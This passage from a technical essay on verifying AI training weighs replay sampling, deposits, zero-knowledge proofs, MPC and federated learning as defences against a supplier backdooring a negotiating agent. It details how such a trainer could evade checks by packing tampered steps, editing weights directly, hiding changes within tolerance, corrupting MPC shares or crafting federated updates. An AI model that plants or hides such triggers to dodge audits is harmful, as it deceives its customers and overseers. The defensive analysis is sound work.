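| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.2% |

At a given sampling rate, the chance of catching A depends on how many steps A needs to tamper with, not on the length of the run. A 1% sample is as likely to catch at least one of 250 tampered steps in a run of a million steps as in a run of ten thousand, though replaying the sample from the longer run takes a hundred times as much compute.

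In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread undeclared text evenly over the training run and replayed 1% of the updates. The replay caught the tampering almost every time once the amount of undeclared text reached the range that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. The measured detection rates closely matched the theoretical predictions.

But A has no reason to spread its examples evenly. It could pack them into a few batches, though this might affect the weights more visibly. In one of the OVIG experiments, an attacker changed ten chosen answers, one at a time, interfering with 100 of 10,000 steps each time. Every attempt worked, and the networks' overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. At p = 1%, B would have had a 37% chance of missing all 100 steps.

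A could also avoid poisoned examples by editing the network directly, as Eggen and colleagues do when they amplify a direction in the output layer, and logging the edited weights as the result of an ordinary update. This requires falsifying only one step, which a 1% sample would miss 99 times out of 100. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheating trainer would need about 100 complete runs before one escaped detection. By the formula, this holds for a trainer who tampers with about 460 updates, but one who tampers with a single update would probably succeed on the first attempt.

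B can improve its odds by making some steps more likely to be replayed than others. Jia and colleagues found that a small image classifier forgot a backdoor planted only at the start of training. A trigger planted near the end has less time to fade, so B should replay all the final steps and sample the rest. It should also replay the steps that moved the weights furthest, as proof-of-learning does, because a direct edit may move them unusually far. A could split the edit into smaller pieces, but each piece would be another false step for B to find. If A needed 250 pieces to avoid notice, the 1% sample would catch at least one of them 92% of the time. An edit that is both small and durable would defeat this plan, and nobody has established how small such an edit can be.

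The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes tampering. If a replay exposes it only half the time, because A's change often fits within the tolerance, p effectively drops to 0.5%, and the chance of missing all 250 tampered steps rises from 8% to 29%. Exact replay has a clear advantage here over any comparison with a tolerance.

Sampling whole stretches can be worse still. OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation when the committee audits 5% of the run in stretches of 2,000 steps. A run of a million steps has 500 such stretches, so the committee repeats 25. If A puts 250 tampered steps into one stretch, the committee will miss them 95% of the time. If it could pick 5% of the individual steps, it would miss all 250 only about three times in a million. But the committee can replay a single step only if it has the weights from just before it. Storing the trained part of the model after every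 step would take about 91 terabytes in OVIG's example, compared with about 46 gigabytes for one copy every 2,000 steps.

Liu and Sharma's sketches avoid this problem by checking each sampled update while the weights are still in memory. Replicated execution, by contrast, multiplies the work by the number of providers. If the client repeats m stretches of k steps in a run of T steps, it catches a single tampered step with a probability of at most mk/T. This requires mk(n − 1) extra steps, where n is the number of providers. In the example Jia and colleagues use to estimate overhead, a run has 45 stretches. Repeating five of them gives at most an 11% chance of catching one bad step and, with 16 providers, takes as much computation as 1.7 additional runs.

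A must not be able to predict or repeat the random draw, whatever B samples. OVIG has the trainer first publish a hash of its records, then derives the sample from that hash and a random value that becomes public later. A and B could take the random value from the drand beacon. Liu and Sharma's scheme registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so A can't keep restarting until the sample misses its bad steps.

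### Making up for a small sample with deposits

A small chance of being caught can still deter A if it has enough to lose. OVIG requires a deposit L from the trainer. If all the sampled stretches pass, the trainer gets back the deposit and receives a reward R. If one fails, it loses both. Let D be the chance that the audit catches a cheat, η the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest run, and V what the cheat is worth to the trainer. Honest training then pays better on average if

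(D − η)(R + L) > (C_honest − C_cheat) + (1 − D)V

where the two Cs are the costs of honest and dishonest training. A provider that cheats to save computing time makes the first term on the right positive. A doesn't save anything by planting an escape clause, so at best that term is zero, and A must have at least

R + L = (1 − D)V / (D − η)

at stake before honesty pays.

Suppose the escape clause would earn A $1 million and the audit never rejects honest work. With a 1% sample, A would need to stake about $88,000 to be deterred from tampering with 250 steps, $9.5 million for ten steps and $99 million for one. A stake of $88,000 is modest for a large supply contract, but few firms would lock up $99 million to make a promise credible.

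OVIG's own deposits are far lower, at $493 for a 5% audit and $2,436 for a 1% audit. Each is about $24 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's fee. Deposits of this size suit a cheap fine-tuning job on which a provider might cut corners, but they would not deter someone planting a valuable trigger.

Mistaken rejections make large deposits even less practical. OVIG's design allows for a mistaken rejection rate of η = 0.5%. For the single tampered step, this doubles the amount A must have at stake to $198 million. An honest A would then face a 0.5% risk of losing it all to hardware noise, an average loss of about $1 million, which is as much as a dishonest A would gain from the escape clause. Exact replay would remove most of this risk, and so would a rule that A loses nothing until a judge has repeated the disputed step.

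The formula treats the trainer as one rational actor that can pay. If an engineer planted the trigger to sell it to an outsider, the firm's deposit wouldn't deter the engineer much, though it would give the firm a reason to watch its staff. A small supplier might go bankrupt before it paid. B could also be tempted to report false failures if it received the money, so the contract should send forfeited deposits to someone else.

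B can raise D without replaying more steps at the start. Srivastava and colleagues have the client call in a verifier only when it suspects cheating, and A and B could likewise leave the steps outside the first sample unchecked until B becomes suspicious. If the agent cancels an order and blames a shortage, for example, B could demand a replay of the entire run. B would only have to prove that a step in the log was false, not that the shortage was invented.

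Say there is a 20% chance that B becomes suspicious and that the full replay then finds the false step. Combined with a 1% sample at the start, this gives

D = 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 21%

If A also had to give back its gains, about $3.8 million at stake would be enough to deter a single tampered step, compared with $99 million for the sample alone. The estimate depends heavily on the 20% figure, and a careful A would use its trigger rarely and with plausible excuses.

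This only works if the records are kept for as long as the contract lasts. Otherwise, A could delete them after the first audit and claim it was an accident. Under Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a trainer who doesn't produce a requested value in time fails the audit. A and B could apply the same rule to missing records, or leave an encrypted copy with a neutral party.

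## Cryptographic proofs that training was done as stated

Replay doesn't check the steps B skips, and it can miss changes small enough to pass as hardware noise. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* solves both problems. A computes the proof from the records of its run, and B checks it without seeing the weights or the data. The drawback is that proving an update takes far longer than carrying it out.

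### What the proof claims

In Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues' *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), such a proof shows that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and reveals nothing else about either. For A and B, the public part would consist of the recipe R (the code, architecture and settings), the seed s, a commitment c_D to the data and a commitment c_θ to the final weights. A proves that it knows data D and weights θ for which

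Commit(D) = c_D, Commit(θ) = c_θ and θ = Train_R(D, s)

The seed must come from the joint coin flip, not from A alone. If A wants to keep the seed secret, the proof can replace the auditor. A keeps r_A hidden and proves that s = r_A ⊕ r_B, where r_A is the string it committed to for the coin flip.

### One update as a list of equations

Proof systems of this kind add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime, so A has to scale its weights and round them. With a scale of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.25 becomes 250.

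Take one layer with weights W, and let X hold its inputs, one row per example. An update then has three parts:

1. In the forward pass, the layer computes Z = XW and then H = ReLU(Z), which sets negative values to zero.
2. The backward pass starts from the network's error and works back. If G_H describes how the error depends on H, then G_Z equals G_H wherever Z is positive and zero elsewhere. The gradient for the weights is G_W = XᵀG_Z.
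3. The optimizer step gives the new weights W′ = W − ηG_W, where η is the learning rate.

The matrix products and the subtraction already consist of additions and multiplications. ReLU doesn't, because it has to compare each value with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, solve this by having the prover supply the absolute values M of Z, and a list S with a 1 wherever Z is positive and a 0 elsewhere. ReLU and its backward pass then become

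Z = M ⊙ (2S − 1), H = M ⊙ S, G_Z = G_H ⊙ S

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If an entry of Z is −3, then M is 3 and S is 0, so H and G_Z are both 0. A also has to prove that S contains only zeros and ones and that M contains no negative numbers. B can test all three equations together by multiplying the second by a random number r and the third by r², then adding them up. If any of the three is false, the total will almost certainly be wrong.

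Language models also need exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles these with public tables that list every permitted input next to its output. The prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. A single table for every possible input would be enormous, so *zkLoRA* splits each input into five digits and gives each digit a table of 65,536 entries.

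Other equations link the updates. The new weights from one update must be the old weights of the next, the first weights must come from the seed, and each batch must contain the examples that the seed selects from the committed data. Without these links, A could prove that each update was valid even if the updates did not form one continuous run.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

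Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The bottom-right entry of XW is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. A claims this value, and B wants to check it without doing the multiplication.

A draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line x(t) = 3 + t gives 3 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1, and w(t) = 6 + 2t gives 6 and 8. A sends B their product:

g(t) = (3 + t)(6 + 2t) = 18 + 12t + 2t²

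B checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. It then picks a random t, say 10, and checks that g(10) = 338 equals x(10) × w(10) = 13 × 26.

If A had claimed 51, it would have needed a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, such as 18 + 13t + 2t². At t = 10 this gives 348, and B would notice. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and Liao and colleagues draw t from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so A has practically no chance of getting a false claim past B.

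This is one round of the *sumcheck* protocol. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To check the whole matrix at once, B first combines the rows and columns using random multipliers.

B still needs the values of x and w at the random point. A supplies them using a polynomial commitment, a fingerprint of the whole matrix that lets A prove the matrix's value at one chosen point. Extra random numbers mask the values so that B learns nothing about the individual entries. Liao and colleagues also replace B's random choices with hashes of everything A has sent so far. A can therefore write the proof without B's help, and a judge or another customer can check the same proof later.

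### What exactness gives firm B

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates this chance as about 2⁻¹²⁷ for proofs about a single forward pass of a language model. The sumcheck part of this error hardly depends on the size of the model. Even if A's run needed a million proofs of that strength, the chance of a false one being accepted would be below 10⁻³².

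A proof of the whole run would almost certainly expose a single tampered update, even if A had changed only one weight by the smallest possible amount, whereas a 1% replay sample would probably miss it. Hardware noise also can't cause an honest run to fail. In OVIG's deposit formula, D would be almost 1 and η almost 0, so A would need to deposit almost nothing.

The guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a program that checks all the equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a failure of the second condition in a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving what a language model computed from an input. The code didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after the researchers changed the weights. For B, one missing equation could be as bad as an unchecked training step, so B should have its own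 experts examine the list of equations before it relies on a proof.

### From a thousand weights to several billion

Garg, Goel and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Liang and colleagues report that, for a model with about a thousand weights, the commitments took roughly an hour and the proof ten minutes. The proof was 350 megabytes and took 30 seconds to check.

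In the same year, Sun and colleagues proved training updates for a network with eight layers and over 10 million weights. Each proof took less than a second on CIFAR-10 pictures in batches of 64. This was possible because the prover commits to the values entering and leaving every ReLU, so it no longer has to prove the layers one after another. It can stack similar matrix products from different layers and updates and prove them together.

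Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, keeps the proof small however long the training run is. After each update, the prover produces a new proof that also covers the validity of the previous one, so B has to check only the last. In the preprint, checking the proof took about a tenth of a second for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, and proving each update took 22 minutes with batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues quote a proving time of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, from the later conference version. At that rate, one machine would need more than two years to prove a run of 78,000 updates, the length of the runs that Jia and colleagues logged for proof-of-learning.

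ZkAudit, also from 2024, adds a second stage. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask for the result of a function of their choice. B could use this to find out, for example, how many training examples end with a cancelled order without seeing any of them, but it would still need to know what to ask.

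Most training proofs for language models cover LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small add-on matrices. Liao and colleagues proved single updates for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. With one training example per update, proving took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. They prove the weight update with matrix arithmetic alone, whereas AdamW, an optimizer many trainers use, also requires division and square roots.

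*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that supports AdamW, takes only 17 to 31 seconds per update, and folds the proofs of all updates into one that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. But Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for these figures, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

Xia and colleagues also retested the system of Liao and colleagues, now called VeriLoRA. Wang is an author of both papers, so the test wasn't independent. For a model with 7 billion weights and an example of 2,048 tokens, proving an update took 253 seconds, which they say is 11,100 times as long as the update itself. That ratio looks too high, because it implies that an ordinary update takes 23 milliseconds, and their graphics chip would need longer than that for the forward pass alone, even at top speed. They also give a ratio of about 1,000,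 based on the original paper, which is more plausible.

If A fine-tuned such a model on 10,000 examples of this length, the proofs would take one chip about 29 days. A could split the work across many chips, because after the run it has the values for every update. This might be affordable for a large supply contract.

B would save no computing time, however, because checking the proof of one update took about 40 seconds, far longer than repeating the update. B could avoid this if A combined the proofs, as Kaizen does. Otherwise, the benefits for B are that the check is exact and that it can check a run whose data A would never have shown it.

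The proof takes even more computation if A trains its agent through practice negotiations, because A would also have to prove that the network produced each message. Xia and colleagues list a system that can prove 86 tokens of generated text per minute for a model with 270 million weights. Proving a thousand negotiations of 2,000 tokens each would take that system about 16 days, and a capable negotiating agent would be many times larger than that model.

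All the LoRA proofs also begin with a finished base model, so they can't rule out a trigger that it already contained.

### Whole numbers and the real run

Graphics chips normally train networks in floating-point arithmetic, in which every number has its own scale and a limited number of digits, but the proofs use whole numbers. Xia and colleagues describe the usual practice as training and running a model in floating point, then rounding it to whole numbers and repeating the computation for the proof. The proof is exact for the repeated computation but doesn't cover the original one.

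For training, the gap could be large. When Jia and colleagues honestly repeated a ResNet-20 run, rounding differences alone led to weights far from the original. A whole-number version of A's run would probably end up at least as far from the floating-point version. If A deployed the floating-point weights, B would have a valid proof, but for a network that A doesn't use.

A could instead prove each update separately. It would round the logged weights, prove the update in whole-number arithmetic, and show that the result is close to the next logged weights. This check needs a tolerance, and A could again hide small changes within it.

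The better solution is for A to deploy the network that the whole-number run produces. The proof then covers exactly the weights that B will deal with, though the network may perform slightly worse. Akgül and colleagues report that their whole-number approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether training in such number formats preserves accuracy. If A converts the finished weights to another format before deployment, the proof must also cover the conversion.

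Training in whole numbers would also make replay easier. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so different chips would produce identical results without the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues. If A were willing to show its data to a verifier, exactly replaying the entire run would take about as much computation as the training, rather than a thousand times as much.

### Proving the result instead of the run

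The proofs described so far cover the whole training process, so the work grows with the number of updates. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) instead base their proof on how near the finished model is to the optimum. This suits simple models with a single best solution. Deep networks have a huge number of roughly equally good solutions, some of which may contain a trigger.

Liang and colleagues drop the training process altogether and prove how well the finished model performs. In their protocol, zkLLMPoT:

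1. The auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on the next token, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer proves the value that the committed model achieves on those sequences.

The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it requires does not grow with the number of training updates. For sequences of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the trainer also needs 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights, and can reuse that commitment for later audits.

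Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations, made with synthetic numbers. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. They also use a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so A would have to deploy a network with the same rounded weights.

But the speed doesn't help B against an escape clause. Suppose h is a clean network and h̃ is the same network with the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues added. B can't find an input on which the two differ, so its test set S will almost certainly not contain one. Then h̃(x) = h(x) for every x in S, and therefore

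L(h̃, S) = L(h, S)

for any objective L that depends only on the network's answers. A can honestly prove the value for h̃, and it will be exactly the value that the clean network would have achieved. B gains nothing by narrowing the acceptable range or by repeating the audit with new sequences. Keeping the sequences secret until A has committed doesn't help either, since A didn't need to know them to plant the trigger.

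The same is true of every black-box undetectable backdoor, because this kind of audit is a black-box test. B chooses inputs, learns a number calculated from the outputs, and then accepts or rejects.

Because zkLLMPoT makes the architecture public, A may have to build its signature check out of the ordinary layers of a language model. Kalavasis and colleagues extended such backdoors to language models only under a very strong assumption about obfuscation, but A may not need a proven guarantee. If its trigger is a sequence of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, and a test set of a million sequences with 512 tokens each would cover fewer than a billion of them. A network trained to react to the trigger might also react to similar sequences, which would improve B's odds of finding it, but B couldn't count on that.

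Even if B happened to include the trigger, it might not notice, because the proof gives only the average loss for the whole set. If one sequence in a hundred contained the trigger and its loss per token rose by 3, the average would rise by only 0.03. That is a tenth of the difference of about 0.3 that Liang and colleagues cite as the effect of adapting a model to a new subject.

A proof of the training process would rule out h̃ without testing it on any input, because the agreed run doesn't produce h̃'s weights. If A had instead planted the trigger through training data that B accepted, both kinds of proof would pass.

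B could still use zkLLMPoT after the contract has started. Suppose A's agent cancels an order and cites a shortage. If A had to log all the agent's inputs, including those from A's own price feed, B could submit those exact inputs and the cancellation message as a test sequence. A would have to prove how likely the committed network was to write that message. A very low probability would suggest that A had deployed a different network. A high probability would give B a specific input to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether someone had planted the response or the network had learned it by accident.

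## Training inside secure multiparty computation

In all the schemes described so far, A trains the network and B checks A's work. The two firms could instead train it together, so that neither can complete an update without the other. *Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) would let them do this without showing each other their data. They split every number into random-looking shares, and each firm calculates only with its own shares.

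### Calculating with shares

Suppose the firms use only the numbers from 0 to 99 and keep just the last two digits of any result. They split a weight w = 7 into 62 for A and 45 for B, which add up to 107 and so represent 7. They split an input x = 5 into 31 for A and 74 for B. A single share looks random and reveals nothing about w or x.

To add w and x, each firm adds its own two shares. A gets 93 and B gets 19 (the last two digits of 119), and these are shares of 12. The firms don't need to exchange any messages.

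Multiplication is harder, because w × x depends on products of A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The firms hold all three in shares and don't know the numbers themselves:

| Number | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 50 | 53 |
| b = 8 | 90 | 18 |
| c = 24 | 11 | 13 |

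The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each firm subtracts its share of a from its share of w and sends the other the result. A sends 12 and B sends 92, so both learn that e = w − a = 4.
2. They do the same with x and b. A sends 41 and B sends 56, so both learn that d = x − b = 97, which stands for −3.
3. Each firm multiplies its share of a by d and its share of b by e, and adds both results to its share of c. A also adds e × d. A gets 11 − 150 + 360 − 12 = 209, or 9. B gets 13 − 159 + 72 = −74, or 26.

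The new shares, 9 and 26, add up to 35, which is 7 × 5. This works because w = a + e and x = b + d, so wx = c + da + eb + ed. Revealing e and d discloses nothing about w or x as long as a and b stay secret and the firms use each triple only once.

The triples don't depend on the data, so an outside dealer can supply them in advance. The dealer must not collude with either firm. If it told A the value of a, A could add e and obtain w. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) notes that trusted hardware or a protocol between the two parties could replace the dealer.

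Real systems keep 64 binary digits instead of two decimal ones. They scale fractions up to whole numbers, much as the proof systems do.

### A training step on shares

Most of a training step needs only additions and multiplications, including the matrix products in the forward and backward passes and the final subtraction that updates the weights. Nonlinear functions are harder to compute. To apply ReLU, the firms must compute whether a number is negative without either of them learning the answer. They convert their shares of the number into shares of its binary digits and run a comparison circuit on them. The circuit produces shares of a bit that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The firms multiply the number by this bit and reuse the bit in the backward pass.

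*Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) estimates that a comparison takes about ten times the resources of multiplying two whole numbers, and that divisions, exponentials and inverse square roots take about a hundred times. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use these operations for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Optimizers such as Adam use them too.

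The firms have to build each of these functions from simpler operations. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for fine-tuning a language model, computes an exponential by dividing the input by 128, applying a polynomial that is accurate for small numbers, and squaring the result seven times to undo the division. GELU and softmax cause 18.4 of the 25.9 gigabytes of traffic in a typical step. The matrix products in the forward pass cause only 0.7 gigabytes, partly because the base model is public and multiplying a share by a public number requires no messages.

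### What the firms gain over a log

When B verifies training from a log, A controls the run and B looks for signs of tampering afterwards. In MPC, A and B carry out the training jointly, so A has no run of its own to tamper with. If the protocol also stops A from falsifying its part of the calculation, B doesn't have to choose a tolerance or decide which steps to replay.

The firms can also make the random choices inside the computation, as Keller and Sun do for the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout. As in a joint coin flip, one honest firm is enough to make the draw fair, but here neither firm has to learn the result. Firm A can still quit and force a new draw, but it can't tell whether the old draw would have suited it.

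After the last update, the firms can leave the weights in shares, so nobody ever holds the whole model. A then can't edit the finished network, replace it with another under the agreed protocol, or search its weights for inputs that make it misbehave. However, B can't inspect the weights either, and A's agent can't send a message without B's help, so B could shut the agent down in the middle of a dispute.

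Shared custody would also make the agent slow. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to run trained transformers on private data, cites a baseline in which a run with MPC took more than 50 seconds, mostly on nonlinear functions. A's agent would have to run its network once for every word fragment it writes, so a whole message could take much longer. That delay might be acceptable for a supply contract, but not for trading on a fast market.

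The firms could avoid the delay by giving A the complete weights at the end. They would first have to compute a hash of the weights inside MPC and reveal it to both sides. B could then compare the deployed network with the hash, but because A runs the server, B would again need a reliable way to do this.

Unlike a proof of training, MPC gives assurance only to those who take part. If A later wanted to use the same network with another customer, that customer would have to trust that A and B hadn't planted a trigger together.

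### Protocols for parties that cheat

Cryptographers call parties *semi-honest* if they follow the protocol but try to learn the others' secrets from the messages they receive, and *malicious* if they may deviate from it in any way. Most MPC systems for machine learning protect only against semi-honest parties. That is enough for hospitals that want to pool patient records and trust one another to run the right software. It isn't enough for B, because a firm that wants to plant an escape clause has good reason to break the protocol.

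In the multiplication above, A could add 10 to its share of the product, turning 9 into 19. The shares would then stand for 45 instead of 35, and B would see nothing unusual. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that a cheater can use errors of this kind to plant a backdoor without seeing the weights or the other parties' data.

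Their attack takes over one unit in the network's hidden layer. During training, the cheater keeps adding fixed amounts to the gradients so that the unit responds strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to ordinary inputs. The cheater also strengthens the connection from this unit to the output it wants. In simulations with small two-layer networks, the trigger nearly always worked, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most four percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that fear for its reputation won't reliably deter a cheater, because the other parties are unlikely to notice the attack.

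A common defence attaches a check value αx to every shared number x. The firms also hold the secret number α only in shares, so A doesn't know it. If A adds 10 to its share of x, it also has to add 10α to its share of the check value. When numbers come from a large enough range, A has practically no chance of guessing 10α. B notices the mismatch when the firms verify the check values, and stops.

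The price of this protection depends on how many parties are honest. Keller and Sun speak of an honest majority when more than half of the parties follow the protocol and keep its secrets. With only two firms, a single cheater already rules out an honest majority, so A and B need a protocol that works without one. Keller and Sun measured the traffic for one exponential with one corrupt party:

| Parties | Semi-honest | Malicious |
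|---|---|---|
| Three | 16 kilobits | 323 kilobits |
| Two | 813 kilobits | 121,747 kilobits |

Protection against a malicious party thus requires almost 400 times as much traffic with two parties as with three. A and B could greatly reduce this traffic by bringing in an auditor as a third party. But many three-party protocols give each party overlapping pieces of every secret, and as Li and colleagues explain, any two parties who collude can break the protection. If A bribed the auditor, B would lose the secrecy of its data and the assurance that the training was correct.

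### What training has cost so far

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) presented the first system for training neural networks in MPC. Two servers trained a network with about 118,000 weights on MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and reached an accuracy of 93.4%. The training took about 70 minutes, but generating the triples would have taken the servers an estimated 80 hours. When the data owners generated the triples instead, the total fell to seven hours. This shortcut is safe only if the data owners don't collude with the servers, so A and B can't use it, because they would be both the data owners and the servers.

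In 3.5 hours, Keller and Sun reached 99.2% accuracy on the same pictures, within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary training. A two-party version took just under five days to reach 98.6%.

Since 2025, researchers have moved on to transformers. The best results are for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 with about 355 million weights. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that updating all the weights takes about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic per step for texts of 512 tokens. The table compares complete runs that taught the model to tell positive from negative film reviews, most of which are a single short sentence.

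| Method | What the parties train | Accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, as reported in *SecP-Tuning* | All weights | 85.4% | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | A prompt added to the text | 88.1% | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| Xie and colleagues | A small adapter | 86.4% | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |

*SecP-Tuning* reduces traffic by avoiding the backward pass. The data owner receives the model's answers, calculates the loss on its own computer and adjusts the prompt by trial and error. The method is unsuitable for A and B because one firm would again carry out the updates alone.

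Xie and colleagues keep the whole update in secret shares, including the backward pass and the optimizer. Their adapter has only about 131,000 weights, and they trained it on 32 sentences. The same training outside MPC reached 86.7% accuracy. On three other tasks, accuracy inside and outside MPC differed by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

The gap comes mainly from rounding. After a multiplication, each party scales its share back down by itself, which saves messages but very rarely produces an enormous error. The system detects these errors by the size of the gradient and discards the update without either party learning of it. It discarded about 10% of the updates for film reviews and half of those for longer customer reviews.

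Longer texts also increase training time and data transfer. For the customer reviews, which averaged 100 tokens, training took 11.8 hours and transferred 20.5 terabytes. These times assume a fast local network. Over a slower connection, such as one between two cities, even the run on film reviews took 27.7 hours.

Both systems protect only against semi-honest parties, so neither gives B what it needs. If protection against malicious parties raised the traffic tenfold, the 3.9 terabytes would become 39 and the 2.5 hours would become about 25, because the connection already limits the speed. In Keller and Sun's two-party measurements for one exponential, the traffic rose by a factor of about 150. The same increase here would mean 585 terabytes and about 16 days. Both estimates are rough, and the system would still need a trusted dealer. Even so, a firm could probably afford to train a small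 adapter this way. But A's agent would probably be a much larger model that has to write messages, not just sort reviews into two groups.

### Data that the other firm never sees

MPC hides each firm's data, including any poisoned examples, from the other. A protocol that withstands malicious parties guarantees only that the firms train correctly on whatever data they enter. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) simulated 20 data owners training a network together. When one owner poisoned its data, the resulting backdoor worked every time, and the usual accuracy tests didn't reveal it.

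B can't look through A's examples or run ordinary data-cleaning tools on them, both of which it could do with a readable log. In the system by Xie and colleagues, the data owner saves traffic by running the first 16 of the model's 24 layers on its own computer and entering only the results. A could therefore enter numbers that no real text would produce. To prevent this, B would have to insist on including those layers in the joint computation, which would roughly triple the number of layers the firms run in shares.

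*Helen* (2019), a system for training simpler models in the presence of malicious parties, suggests some ways to reduce this risk. The parties can check inside the computation that all inputs lie within certain limits. This requires two comparisons per number, which takes little computation compared with training, because the parties check each number once but use it in many multiplications. But the check would not catch negotiations in which the order is cancelled whenever the price ends in certain digits, because they contain only normal values.

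Another suggestion is cross-validation, which can identify parties whose data don't help the model. To measure whether the data help, A and B would have to train additional versions of the network inside MPC, multiplying the computation. A could still pass the test by mixing a few poisoned examples into a large and useful dataset.

Chaudhari and colleagues propose that each owner train its own model and submit that, instead of its data, to the secure computation. The computation discards inaccurate models and combines the rest by vote on each answer. For one neural network, this made training 39 times faster than an existing four-party system and cut communication by a factor of 36. It withstood up to nine dishonest owners out of 20. With two owners, however, the honest model can't outvote the dishonest one, and A would again be training its model where B can't see it.

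If B later catches the agent misbehaving, the firms could try to trace the cause. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) compares the direction in which each owner's examples pushed the model with the direction that produces the suspicious answer. It uses records that the parties store during training and does not reveal the examples. The method could help a court decide who should lose a deposit, but it assumes that only a minority of the data owners are dishonest, and B has to notice the misbehaviour first.

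The safest option is to train only on data that both firms have seen and accepted. A would have to leave out its private negotiation records or show them to B, and B could still overlook a poisoned example. There would also be less reason to use MPC, because if A were willing to let B have the weights too, each firm could repeat the whole run on its own computers and compare the results, with far less computation than training on secret shares. The main remaining reasons for MPC would be to keep the weights secret and to prevent A from holding the complete network.

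### Why exchanging updates is not enough

In federated learning, the firms also keep their data to themselves, but each calculates its own update and sends it to the others or to a central server, which combines the updates. This avoids most of the extra computation and communication that MPC requires, but nobody checks how a firm arrived at its update.

Suppose the current weights are w and the firms average their updates u_A and u_B. The new weights are then

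w′ = w + (u_A + u_B) / 2

If A wants the network to end up with weights w* that contain a trigger, it can send

u_A = 2(w* − w) − u_B

and the new weights will be exactly w*. A has to know B's update for this, but near the end of training honest updates are usually small, so A could come close by guessing. B could reject unusually large updates, in which case A could spread the change over many rounds.

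A can do this because it sees the current weights in every round of federated learning. Jagielski and colleagues point out that all earlier attacks on federated learning relied on this knowledge. In MPC with protection against malicious parties, A never sees the weights during training and can't choose an update. It can only choose its data, and the firms can require A to enter that data before they draw the starting weights.

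## Jointly supervised data centres and attested hardware

A and B could avoid the slow computation on secret shares if they had a machine that neither could tamper with. They could load the recipe, the data and the seed onto it and train at close to normal speed. They would then rely much less on mathematics and more on guards, sealed rooms and the chips' security features.

### Building an agent while both sides watch

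In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two ways for AIs to cooperate. They could trade, but would then have to enforce their agreements. They could also merge, by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they owned. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive, partly because each AI would only have to check the new one during its construction. That seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

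To check an existing AI, an inspector has to work backwards from the machine. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggests copying the AI's processor memory, reconstructing the program and proving that it has the desired properties, but calls this a hard, unsolved problem. If B did this to A's agent, it would recover only a list of weights, which can still hide a backdoor.

A and B can benefit from Dai's idea without merging if they train the network somewhere both can watch. Dai imagined each AI verifying that the new one would pursue the agreed goal, but A and B can verify only that the training follows the agreed recipe.

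Dai also considered AIs that rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change, but asked who could be the third party when only two groups are left. Unlike two firms, which can hire an auditor, two rival superpowers may not find anyone they both trust.

### How a chip attests to a training run

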